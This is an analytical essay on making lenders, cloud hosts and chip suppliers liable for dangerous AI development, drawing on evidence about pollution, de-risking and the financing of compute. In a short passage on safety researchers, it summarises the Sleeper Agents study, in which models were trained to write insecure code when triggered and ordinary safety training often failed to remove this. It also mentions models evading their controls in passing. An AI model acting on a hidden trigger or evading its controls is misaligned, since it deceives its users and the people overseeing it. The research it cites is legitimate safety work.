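The Eleventh Circuit assumed that a liable lender would make its borrower more careful. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that the opposite can happen when the borrower is judgment-proof. His model has the firm's owner, a lender and a potential victim. Lenders compete, so each charges just enough to break even. The lender cannot write the owner's precautions into the contract, and an accident bankrupts the firm. The argument then runs as follows:

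1. The law makes the lender pay for accidents, so the lender raises its price to cover the expected bill.
2. The owner can pay the higher price only if there is no accident, because after an accident it has nothing.
3. The owner therefore keeps less when things go well and still gets nothing when they go badly.
4. The gap between the two outcomes is the owner's only reason to take care. The gap has shrunk, so the owner takes less.

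Let S be what the owners keep if there is no accident and the lender is not liable, x their spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and L the lender's liability if one happens. The lender breaks even by adding a charge r such that (1 − p)r = pL. The owners choose x to maximise (1 − p(x))(S − r) − x. Raising L raises r, so the owners have less to lose from an accident.

Suppose success would leave the start-up's owners with $4.2 billion after they repaid the bank, and a disaster would leave them with nothing. The $20 million programme still cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, so to the owners it is worth half a percent of what they stand to lose. The bank cannot see whether they have carried it out.

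| Bank's liability | Bank's extra charge | Owners keep if all goes well | Value of the programme to them | Do they pay $20 million for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $4.2 billion | $21 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $4.15 billion | $20.7 million | Yes |
| $50 billion | $505 million | $3.7 billion | $18.5 million | No |

Making the bank liable for the full $50 billion doubles the chance of disaster. The bank's charge in the last row assumes that the owners skip the programme, but they would skip it even if the bank trusted them to run it and charged only $251 million. This result depends on the bank being unable to check whether they run the programme. If it could check, it would make the programme a condition of the loan, because the programme would cut its expected liability by $250 million.

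The $10 billion row suggests why Pitchford favoured partial liability. He found it more efficient than full or zero liability, and as efficient as a rule requiring owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money. With no liability, the lender and the owner might both escape the cost of an accident, and they would then have no reason to agree on terms that reward care. Once an accident would already cost the owner everything, more liability can only reduce the owner's reward for avoiding one. Partial liability can also give victims more of the lender's money than the minimum-investment rule does.

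Later economists changed his assumptions and often got different results. Bellon summarises several models in which the lender has all the bargaining power. Such a lender earns more than it needs to break even, so it can return some of the surplus as a reward for avoiding accidents. In these models, greater liability leads to more care, as long as neither the liability nor the probability of an accident is too large. Pitchford accepted in a 2001 reply, also called *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, that lenders' bargaining power and deep pockets weaken the perverse effect.

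Lewis and Sappington (2001), commenting on Pitchford's article, considered small accidents that do not bankrupt the firm. If the lender can observe these accidents, it can punish the borrower for each one and reward a clean record, which in some cases produces the ideal level of care. This works only if the borrower cannot hide small accidents and whatever prevents them also prevents large ones. The second condition is doubtful for AI, because a developer could stop its chatbot from insulting customers without making a dangerous training run any safer. A lender would probably learn more from reports of models evading their controls.

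In *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, Boyer and Laffont (1997) found that full liability works well if the bank is fully informed about the firm's activities. If the bank cannot tell risky borrowers from safe ones, full liability leads to too little investment, and partial liability does better. In another model, from *Environmental Risks: Should Banks Be Liable?*, a liable bank is more willing to refinance the firm after an accident. An AI developer that expected such a rescue might fear an accident less.

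These disagreements are fundamentally about what a lender can observe and how much the borrower needs that particular lender. The bank supplies most of the start-up's money, so it has considerable bargaining power unless other banks are eager to replace it. It is less well placed to observe the project.

### What happened to pollution

Bellon tested Pitchford's prediction with the 1996 Act, which reduced lenders' liability much more in the Eleventh Circuit than elsewhere. He compared factories in the circuit's three states with factories in the rest of the country before and after the change, matching the EPA's records of toxic releases and violations with confidential census data. The data covered 3,400 factories between 1992 and 1999, 250 of them in the Eleventh Circuit. If Pitchford's effect dominated, those 250 should have become cleaner once their lenders faced less liability.

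These factories' on-site releases of the pollutants that CERCLA covers rose by about 13% relative to those of factories elsewhere. The share with at least one hazardous-waste violation rose by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 11.9%. The factories were also less likely to invest in changing their production processes to reduce waste. Their air pollution, which CERCLA does not cover, hardly changed.

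The increase was larger at firms with heavy debts, at firms close to bankruptcy and for chemicals that cause cancer. Lenders have the most influence over indebted firms and the most to fear from those near bankruptcy, so this pattern suggests liable lenders had been supervising their borrowers. When the liability went away, output did not change measurably, although employment rose by 2%. Lender liability seems to have reduced pollution without reducing production, at least at these factories.

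The size of the effect is uncertain. Only one court circuit changed its rule, and the estimate for violations turns negative if Bellon leaves out controls for trends over time. The EPA's lenient rule was also in force from 1992 to 1994, so lenders in the three states had some protection during much of the "before" period. The 2021 draft reported a 37% fall in investment in cleaner processes, while the 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* reports a 14.7% fall in abatement investment. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* also reports that lenders with more liability offered worse loan terms and may have monitored borrowers by lending for shorter periods, which makes borrowers seek approval more often.

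The factories in the study were large, averaging 591 employees, while the bankers' complaints in the early 1990s were mostly about petrol stations, dry cleaners and other small businesses. A study of factories already operating would also miss businesses that never got a first loan.

The 2008 Apex Oil court ruling provides a second test. Companies had previously been able to shed many clean-up duties in bankruptcy, which left more money for their creditors. The court held that clean-up orders under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a waste law, survive bankruptcy. The clean-up now came first, so creditors of a bankrupt polluter would recover less. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, studied 6,790 facilities belonging to 721 listed American companies from 2003 to 2013, leaving out 2008. They compared heavy emitters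 of the chemicals covered by that law with other facilities, separately for companies near bankruptcy and financially healthier companies.

For heavy polluters near bankruptcy, bond prices fell and bank loans became more expensive. Their releases of the covered chemicals also fell, while releases of other chemicals did not. Chen and colleagues found no sign that companies did this by cutting production or moving it elsewhere. Under the ruling, creditors could lose more of what they had lent, but they did not have to pay anything beyond that. The ruling therefore resembled the partial liability that Pitchford recommended, and creditors still put pressure on polluters.

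Higher interest rates alone may not make borrowers more careful. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, found that banks largely ignored pollution risk in their loan prices until regulators' stress tests made capital scarce. The banks then charged polluters a premium equivalent to a one- or two-notch drop in credit rating, but the polluters' emissions did not fall. Stress tests do not make a bank liable for a spill, so this result is compatible with Bellon's. A borrower that pays more whether or not it is careful has no new reason to take care, so the bank has to tie the loan's terms to the borrower's conduct.

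Pollution is easier for lenders to supervise than dangerous AI work. A bank's inspector can look for leaking drums, laboratories know how to test soil, and insurers and courts have decades of clean-up bills to work from. Even so, unlimited liability in the Eleventh Circuit seems to have reduced releases by only about a tenth. A liable lender would probably be good at making a developer follow an established checklist, but much worse at judging a new risk that experts disagree about.

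### Who finances AI

Whether lenders could supervise AI developers also depends on how developers raise money. Much of the money comes from the largest cloud companies, which borrow on the bond market. The Bank of England expected their AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, exceeded $4 trillion (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

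Much of the rest goes through special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to own one set of assets. A vehicle might borrow from private lenders, buy chips and rent them to a developer, with a cloud company guaranteeing the rent. The chips and the rental contract are the lenders' security. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed up to $7.5 billion in 2024 against chips and customer contracts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A lender several contracts away from a training run could truthfully say it knew nothing about the run.

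| Financier | What it can demand | What it can do if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Large shareholder with special rights | Board seats, information, sometimes a veto over major decisions | Vote against the managers, block a decision, withhold new money |
| Small shareholder in a listed company | Published accounts and a vote | Sell the shares |
| Bank or private fund lending directly to the developer | Almost anything the developer will accept, including audits and safety conditions | Withhold the next instalment, demand early repayment |
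| Lender to a vehicle that owns chips | Conditions on the vehicle, which can pass them on in its rental contract | Take over the chips if payments stop |
| Bondholder | The terms in the prospectus, which seldom restrict how a strong company runs its business | Sell the bond, or join other holders in enforcing the terms |

Large shareholders and direct lenders can set conditions on a developer. Small shareholders and most bondholders only hold a claim they can sell. Liability would hardly make them supervise anyone, because each owns too little to justify the cost of investigating and none can act alone. If a cloud company's bondholders were liable, they would sell to investors who asked for a higher return, and the company would pay slightly more to borrow. A developer could also escape its lenders' supervision by replacing bank loans with widely held bonds.

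A lender to a vehicle falls between these groups. It can write safety conditions into the vehicle's contracts, but it usually cares about whether the rent arrives. If the developer stops paying, the lender can rent the chips to someone else. So it loses little if the developer fails and, unless it is liable, nothing if there is a disaster.

Lender liability is therefore most likely to work for the start-up's $1 billion bank loan. The wealthiest developers mostly rely on their own revenue, share sales and the cloud companies' balance sheets for funding.

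### American money in Chinese AI

The United States already holds some financiers responsible for funding AI developers, even if no harm results. U.S. Treasury rules that took effect on 2 January 2025 restrict investment by American people and companies in Chinese firms, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. As with unlicensed exports, the government does not have to prove an underlying wrong.

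| AI system the Chinese firm is developing | Rule for an American investor |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 calculations, mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Prohibited |
| Built only or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, at any size | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^23 calculations, but below the limits above | Notify the Treasury within 30 days |
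| Intended for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots, and not already prohibited | Notify the Treasury within 30 days |

The general limit of 10^25 is a tenth of the threshold at which California's law applies to a developer. Both are based on scale, so the ban applies equally to careful and reckless Chinese laboratories.

Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Creating U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024) explains that investors have these duties only if they know the relevant facts. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that a fact is true, as under the export rules, and having reason to know it. The Treasury also considers whether the investor could have learned the fact through what its summary calls a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", such as asking the Chinese firm and getting assurances in the contract. This is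 much closer to a negligence standard than to wilful blindness, and an investor gains nothing by not asking. An investor that discovers the facts only after the deal must promptly notify the Treasury, under the regulations published by WilmerHale (2024).

The rules mostly do not cover ordinary loans. According to JD Supra's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect*, debt counts only if it gives the lender shareholder-like rights, such as a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors. Loans that can convert into shares also count, but shares traded on a stock exchange are exempt. If the start-up was in Beijing and training a model above the limit, an American venture fund could not buy 1% of it, but an American bank could lend it $1 billion at a normal interest rate if the loan did not break the export rules.

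This makes sense for keeping American expertise and contacts out of Chinese laboratories, because shareholders supply those and lenders usually do not. It makes less sense for stopping dangerous training, because borrowed money buys as much compute as money raised by selling shares. A safety rule copied from this one would have to cover plain loans. Its drafters would also have to decide whether to drive away investors with board seats, who are best able to insist on precautions.

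In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act extends the programme to more countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to more technologies, including high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

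No one seems to have measured the rules' effect well. American venture investment in China had been falling for years before 2025, because of political tension and China's own crackdown on its technology companies, so comparing investment before and after the rules would exaggerate their effect. One early deal shows how investors can stay outside the rules. In 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders whose AI agent ran on other companies' models. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly cleared the deal, partly because Manus had not trained its own model. The Treasury reportedly made inquiries about the investment.

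## How often do firms refuse lawful customers to avoid liability?

Most lenders in one survey from the early 1990s said they had refused loans for fear of clean-up bills, but the survey did not show how many of the rejected borrowers were polluters. Most research on overcompliance, which means refusing or restricting more than the law requires to avoid penalties, has the same weakness. Measuring it properly requires knowing that the customer was lawful, that the firm acted from fear of liability, and how many similar customers it kept. No study has all three. Studies of international banking, copyright notices, advertising websites and payments to Russia provide useful partial measurements, and lawful customers lost services in each case.

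### Banks that lost their links abroad

A bank in Fiji that needs to pay a German supplier usually has no account in Germany. It relies on a correspondent bank, a larger bank that holds deposits for it and makes payments on its behalf. The correspondent can face large penalties if the money turns out to belong to criminals or sanctioned people, although it deals only with the Fijian bank and knows little about that bank's customers.

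The number of active correspondent links fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, while the value of the payments rose (Rice and von Peter 2020, *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*). The decline continued after 2018. The CPMI, a committee of central banks, counted the banks abroad to which each region's banks sent payments. From 2011 to 2022 the count fell by 19% for North America, 34% for Africa, 47% for the rest of the Americas and 63% for Melanesia, which includes Fiji and Vanuatu (CPMI 2023). The CPMI ended its yearly review with the 2022 figures, so this series does not show whether the decline has stopped.

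The count overstates how many customers were cut off because it includes a bank once for every pair of countries in which it is active, and because a bank that loses one correspondent can often send money through another. Rice and von Peter found that a complete loss of access was rare and that most countries could still be reached through longer chains of banks. Small countries are at greater risk of losing access. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a $68 million project, financed by the World Bank, to hire a bank that would step in temporarily when a Pacific bank lost its last links in an important currency. Seven countries have joined the project.

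Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, studied what a lost link does to ordinary exporters. They learned from surveys when 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey had lost correspondents, and compared exporters exposed to those losses with similar exporters that were not. Two of the researchers gave later results in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), which compares firms according to their main bank:

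- A firm whose main bank lost a correspondent became 5.2 percentage points less likely to export in the short term, and 19.8 points less likely after four years.
- Four years after the loss, the affected firms' export revenues were 57% lower than those of similar firms.
- Smaller and younger firms suffered most, as did firms whose bank had few correspondents to begin with.

Some firms partly made up for the loss by selling more at home, while others dismissed workers or closed. The size estimates are uncertain because they rest on so few banks. In the 2023 draft, which compared towns instead of individual firms' banks, the likelihood of exporting had fallen by 35 percentage points after four years. The final version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*, keeps the main finding. Nothing suggests that the exporters, whose own banks were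 customers of the bank that feared a penalty, had done anything wrong.

### Charities and money-transfer firms

Regulators call it de-risking when banks drop whole classes of customer instead of judging each one. Firms that send migrants' earnings home are a common target. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed banks that served such firms. Of the 86 that replied, 40 had closed at least one of these accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons connected with money laundering. Some closures were reasonable because the customer had refused to supply information. Other banks said the cost of checking these customers made them unprofitable to serve, or that serving them attracted more attention from regulators. The survey did not show how many accounts the 40 banks kept.

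Another GAO survey estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border (plus or minus 11 points) had limited or refused accounts for customers considered high-risk because those customers drew extra regulatory oversight. This survey comes closer than the first to measuring how many banks acted out of fear, though a bank that limited a single account would count.

Bank refusals hit Somali-American money-transfer firms unusually hard. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which had served many of them, closed all their accounts. Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* notes that nearly all banks refused these firms, and argues that this is a worse problem than careless refusals by individual banks. Each bank may have judged its own risk sensibly, but the firms were still left without a bank.

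Charities more often met delays than refusals from banks. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits, published a survey of American charities working abroad, with a sample of more than 300 according to Subramanian-Montgomery. Two-thirds had had trouble with banks, according to Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits*, but that includes 37% with delayed transfers and 33% with higher fees. Banks had refused to open accounts for 10% and closed the accounts of 6%. Business Recorder adds that 15% had problems constantly or regularly and that small charities were more likely to have them. The Network campaigns on this issue, so the two-thirds figure is best treated as an upper estimate of the harm.

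According to the trade publication Vixio, Finland's financial supervisor surveyed ten banks in March 2025 and found that they had refused about 11% of companies' applications for accounts in 2024. Money-laundering rules did not explain all of these refusals, but they accounted for about half of the closures of existing company accounts. Some of the refused companies were presumably breaking the law or hiding their owners, so the share of lawful companies refused because of these rules must be lower than 11%.

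### Low profits, bad reputations and real risks

Banks might have dropped these customers even without the threat of liability. In a survey quoted by Rice and von Peter, about 40% of correspondent banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy, and about a third because the relationship was no longer profitable. Only 22% mentioned compliance or reputation. Borchert and colleagues surveyed the dropped banks. Of 91 banks in 28 countries, 37% said the main reason was that they brought in too little business to justify the cost of extra checks, 32% blamed stricter enforcement of the money-laundering rules, and 3% blamed lower demand from their own customers. Both groups' answers may be biased, since a bank that drops a customer would rather call it strategy, and the dropped bank would rather blame American regulators than its own weak controls.

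The timing suggests that enforcement contributed to the loss of links. The study of exporters treats the $8.9 billion penalty against BNP Paribas in June 2014 as the turning point, because it was far larger than expected. In CPMI's figures, Africa's yearly loss of links rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 5.8% in 2016. But Latin America and the Caribbean were already losing about 4% in 2012, and even North America lost a fifth of its links over the decade. A general retreat from a low-margin business must therefore explain part of the fall.

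Some of the refusals also fell on high-risk countries, as the rules intended. Rice and von Peter found that countries the international money-laundering watchdog had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their banking links than other countries. Countries with more corruption also lost more, and growing economies lost fewer. Mergers between banks explained little of the loss. They call their analysis preliminary, and country averages cannot show whether banks dropped only the bad customers in a risky country or everyone there.

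The U.S. Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023, after consulting more than three dozen organisations. It found that profitability was the main factor in de-risking, as Rosenberg (2023), the official responsible, explained in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*. The law firm Davis Polk objected in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that the strategy played down the government's role, since compliance costs and enforcement risk help make customers unprofitable.

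Davis Polk has the better argument. Suppose a small money sender earns a bank $50,000 a year and checking its transfers costs $40,000. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 million penalty would cancel the bank's $10,000 gain. A multinational that costs as much to check but earns the bank $5 million a year would be worth keeping unless that chance was nearly 50%. Liability can therefore be the reason a bank drops a customer even when the bank truthfully says the customer was unprofitable. It also leads banks to drop small customers first, whether or not they are more dangerous.

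The Treasury strategy lists reputation as a separate cause. Banks do worry about bad publicity, but none of these studies separates that worry from their fear of the investigation that would cause the publicity.

### One copyright notice in 25

Online services have to decide which items to remove as well as which customers to refuse. Removing a lawful page costs a host almost nothing. If it ignores a valid copyright notice, it may lose its safe harbour under the American takedown rules, and damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work.

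In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) took a random sample of more than 1,800 takedown requests from 108 million that copyright owners had sent in six months of 2013, nearly all of them to Google's search engine. Reviewers checked each request by hand and found that in 4.2% of cases the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. If the sample was representative, that means about 4.5 million mistaken requests in six months. They also found that 28.4% of requests had some feature that raised a clear question about their validity, such as a possible right to use the work without permission.

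The audit counted bad notices rather than wrongful removals. Google rejects some requests, and a badly drafted notice may still concern a real infringement. In the same researchers' interviews and survey, which covered about three dozen services, some services said they removed material even when they doubted a notice, because losing the safe harbour could ruin them. The law lets users object, but the services reported that users very rarely did. Many senders used software that searched for matching words, so nobody had looked at the page before demanding its removal.

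A cloud host would find it far harder to check a notice that a customer was training a dangerous model than a copyright claim about a song. A mistaken notice would also do more damage, because a host cannot suspend only the suspicious part of a training run.

### Craigslist closes its personals

FOSTA, a 2018 American law on websites that facilitate sex trafficking, had no notice procedure. The law made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. It also removed part of the immunity websites normally have for what their users post.

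Craigslist, the classifieds site, closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote on FOSTA, before the president had signed the law. It said that any service can be misused and that it could not put the rest of its business at risk. Reddit banned several discussion groups at about the same time. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist in Oregon with no connection to trafficking, had found clients through another Craigslist section that also disappeared. He joined a lawsuit against the law.

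Prosecutors barely used the new crime that FOSTA created. The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2021 that the Department of Justice had brought one case under the provision in three years, and that one person had sued for damages under it, a claim a court dismissed. Prosecutors told the auditors that racketeering and money-laundering charges had worked well enough in earlier cases. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit upheld FOSTA by reading it narrowly, as covering little more than aiding and abetting prostitution. By then the personals had been gone for five years. Websites had responded to the broadest possible reading of the law, and few had reason to wait for a court to narrow it.

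The auditors also reported that the market for commercial sex had moved to many smaller sites, some of them hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to find victims and gather evidence. FOSTA was not the only cause, because the FBI had seized Backpage, the dominant site, five days before the law took effect. *Erased* (2020), a survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, found that nearly three-quarters of 98 sex workers who advertised online were less financially secure afterwards, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are weak evidence about sex workers in general. Nobody has counted the lawful dating and massage advertisements that disappeared.

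### Payments for Russia's arms industry

In December 2023 President Biden signed an order threatening foreign banks that handled significant payments for Russia's military industry. The Treasury could cut such a bank off from the American financial system without proving that the bank knew what the payments were for. Any international bank would struggle to survive the resulting loss of access to dollars.

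Foreign banks reacted before the Treasury had punished any of them under the order. Turkish banks began closing Russian companies' accounts early in 2024. The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported in February that Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a Chinese bank popular with Russian importers, had stopped all dealings with Russia. Larger Chinese banks delayed payments for weeks while they asked for documents about the goods. China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16% lower than a year earlier, the first such fall since 2022.

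The US government wanted many of these refusals. The order was meant to stop payments for microchips and machine tools, which Russian importers often disguised as civilian purchases, and the Treasury preferred that banks refuse too many payments rather than too few. Payments for food and medicine were supposed to continue, but a bank cannot tell from a payment instruction whether a shipment of bearings is for a tractor or a tank. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the military industry to cover almost everyone already under its main Russia sanctions, including the country's biggest banks. After that, the safest course for a foreign bank was to refuse nearly any payment that went through those banks.

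The effect was large at first and then faded. Smaller regional banks and paid intermediaries took over many of the payments at a higher price, and China's exports to Russia rose by about 4% in 2024. Russian importers of ordinary goods paid the higher fees along with the arms makers. This is the clearest of these cases of a severe threat quickly changing suppliers' conduct, and it also involved the least effort to spare lawful customers.

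### The backlash against refusals

Politicians did little about the Pacific banks and Somali money senders, but they acted when the refused customers were American and had political allies. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, that directed bank regulators to stop criticising banks on the ground of reputational risk. Regulators also had to look for banks that had dropped customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, and punish those banks where appropriate. Banks were to judge customers individually, on objective evidence of risk. In December 2025 the regulator of national banks said that the nine largest had restricted services to lawful industries such as firearms, coal, tobacco and cryptocurrency.

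It is unclear how often banks closed accounts for political reasons. Reuters found in 2025 that only 35 of more than 8,000 complaints to the federal consumer agency about closed accounts mentioned politics or religion. But banks rarely tell customers the real reason for a closure, so many customers could not have known what to complain about.

The order protects lawful businesses, including the hypothetical start-up. If its bank refused the $1 billion loan because a risky AI project might look bad, regulators could accuse the bank of debanking. If the bank refused after studying the start-up's safety programme, it would have a good defence. A law making lenders liable for dangerous AI work would then be in tension with the order, and banks would probably respond by documenting their decisions in more detail. The order does not cover cloud hosts or chip sellers.

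Officials can also pressure firms to drop customers, but the Supreme Court has limited this. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech on the government's behalf. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

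*Vullo* would protect an AI laboratory if an official pressured its host because the laboratory had criticised the government. It would help much less if the official was worried about a dangerous training run, because the pressure would then be about conduct rather than speech. It does not protect a customer whose host drops them because the host itself fears being sued.

### Whether catastrophe justifies the cost

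A supporter of liability can accept all this evidence and still reasonably argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies losing some customers. In the earlier example, a host destroyed about $5 billion of value by dropping 999 harmless customers along with the dangerous one, to avoid $500 million of expected harm. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion instead of $50 billion, the same 1% chance amounts to $100 billion of expected harm. Refusing everyone would then be worthwhile if it had better than a one-in-twenty chance of stopping the project.

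That chance depends on where the refused customer goes. RegReport's *Treasury urged to look at shifting remittance flows* (2018) recounts the GAO's finding that money kept flowing to fragile countries after transfer firms lost their accounts. Some of it moved into channels that the GAO considers less transparent and more open to laundering. Advertisers of commercial sex went to foreign sites, and Russian importers switched to smaller banks. If the start-up could do the same, the refusals would cost $5 billion and might leave the start-up with a host that watched it less closely. A billion-dollar training run is harder to move than a remittance, so the reply is stronger for AI than for most of these cases, at least for the largest runs.

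For liability to reduce the danger, hosts would also have to refuse the dangerous customers. Banks dropped the accounts that earned least, and a host that reasoned the same way would drop a university before a dangerous start-up that spends hundreds of millions of dollars. Liability large enough to outweigh that revenue would solve this problem, but only if the host could be made to pay and believed it would have to.

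Refusing service may also push customers or their governments to improve. Treasury staff told the GAO that making it easier to send money to high-risk countries could reduce those governments' reasons to reform. Similarly, a laboratory that struggled to rent computers might write down its safety procedures and let an auditor in. But this works only if better procedures get the customer its service back, and a small charity with perfect records could still be too expensive for a bank to check.

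Finally, the loss could be much larger than $5 billion if the refused customers included people who are reducing the danger. If hosts turned away a few dozen safety researchers along with 900 ordinary businesses, the loss would include any accidents the researchers' work would have prevented.

### The AI customers most at risk

Small laboratories are in a similar position to the money senders. Suppose a university team rents 64 chips for a month at $2 an hour each. It would pay about $92,000, and the host might keep $18,000 of that as profit. The $100,000 inspection in the earlier example would cost more than five times as much as the host's profit, so a host that had to inspect every customer would lose money on the team and might refuse it. At the same margin, a start-up that spent $500 million would earn the host $100 million, which would easily cover an inspection. Large developers that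 own their data centres would not face this risk because they don't need a host.

Banks cannot ignore small transfers, because terrorist attacks are cheap. A cloud host, however, could reasonably ignore a customer renting 64 chips if the law covered only very large training runs, because that is too few to train one of the largest models. It could not do so if it might also be liable for a small team that adapted an openly available model to design pathogens.

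Safety researchers are more like the charities in war zones, because their good work can look like what the law forbids. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well until they saw a trigger and then write insecure code, to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the behaviour. It often did not. A host's compliance officer who found those files without an explanation would see a customer building deceptive software. Anthropic is a large company with lawyers who can explain the work, but a doctoral student testing whether a model will help with a dangerous virus may have only a supervisor's letter.

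Like the Pacific banks, foreign firms risk being refused because they are harder to check. A host in Virginia can check an American company's owners fairly easily, while the owners of a start-up in Kuala Lumpur may sit behind several companies in other countries. The export rules already require suppliers to ask where a customer's parent has its headquarters, and refusing the whole region would be simpler. AI companies have begun to set similar restrictions themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned by firms from China or other countries where it does not offer its models, wherever that company operated. It gave legal and security reasons, and some of those customers probably were a risk, but the rule also cut off harmless firms, such as a Singapore software company with a Chinese majority shareholder.

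## Which dangerous AI projects could this liability stop?

Banks and hosts have cut off many lawful customers. Refusals can make up for that harm only by holding back dangerous projects, and whether they do depends on how much a developer needs the firm that refuses. Some developers own almost everything they use, some rent it from their own shareholders, and some need only a few chips for an afternoon.

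### Who holds the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales. Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*).

Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories were using, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

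| Laboratory | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | Main owner of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Cloud hosts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud hosts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceX's xAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The estimates are rough. The range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

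One dangerous training run may need only a small part of this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for a customer's total computation, which multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed in use and the seconds they run. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At a third of that speed, 40,000 of them would take three months to reach 10^26 calculations, the size at which California's law starts to apply. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $170 million, which the hypothetical start-up could afford.

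The start-up would also have a fair chance of finding the chips. The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably goes to other users. If so, the world total was above 12 million, and companies other than the five biggest owners held more than 3.5 million. The start-up needs about 1% of that, though much of it is in China or already rented out. A refusal by all the big hosts would therefore probably delay the start-up and raise its costs, but might not stop the run.

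### Developers that own their machines

Google, Meta and SpaceX are the hardest to stop. A bank could not stop a Google project by refusing to finance it, because Google could pay for it from its other income. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Outside shareholders also have little power at Google and Meta, because the founders hold most of the votes.

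These companies do need someone else to make their chips. Meta and SpaceX buy heavily from Nvidia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia and Google design. If TSMC or Nvidia refused to supply one of these companies, its installed machines would keep working. At the end of 2025, Meta's laboratory had enough machines for about 25 simultaneous runs of 10^26 calculations each. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a company that received no new chips for a year would probably fall well behind its rivals, but it could still finish a dangerous project already under way.

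Nvidia would also have to learn about the project. The case for holding Nvidia liable is weak anyway, because each of these companies could pay for all but the largest disasters.

Even these companies rent some of their machines. Google rents capacity from SpaceX, and Epoch AI notes that Meta has signed deals for cloud compute. Renting capacity to competitors makes SpaceX a facilitator as well as a developer.

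### Laboratories that rent from their shareholders

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so they are much more vulnerable if a supplier refuses to serve them. Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing show how much it depends on suppliers. Its three main hosts are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and all three also own part of Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Second Order by TKN's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). It also has deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

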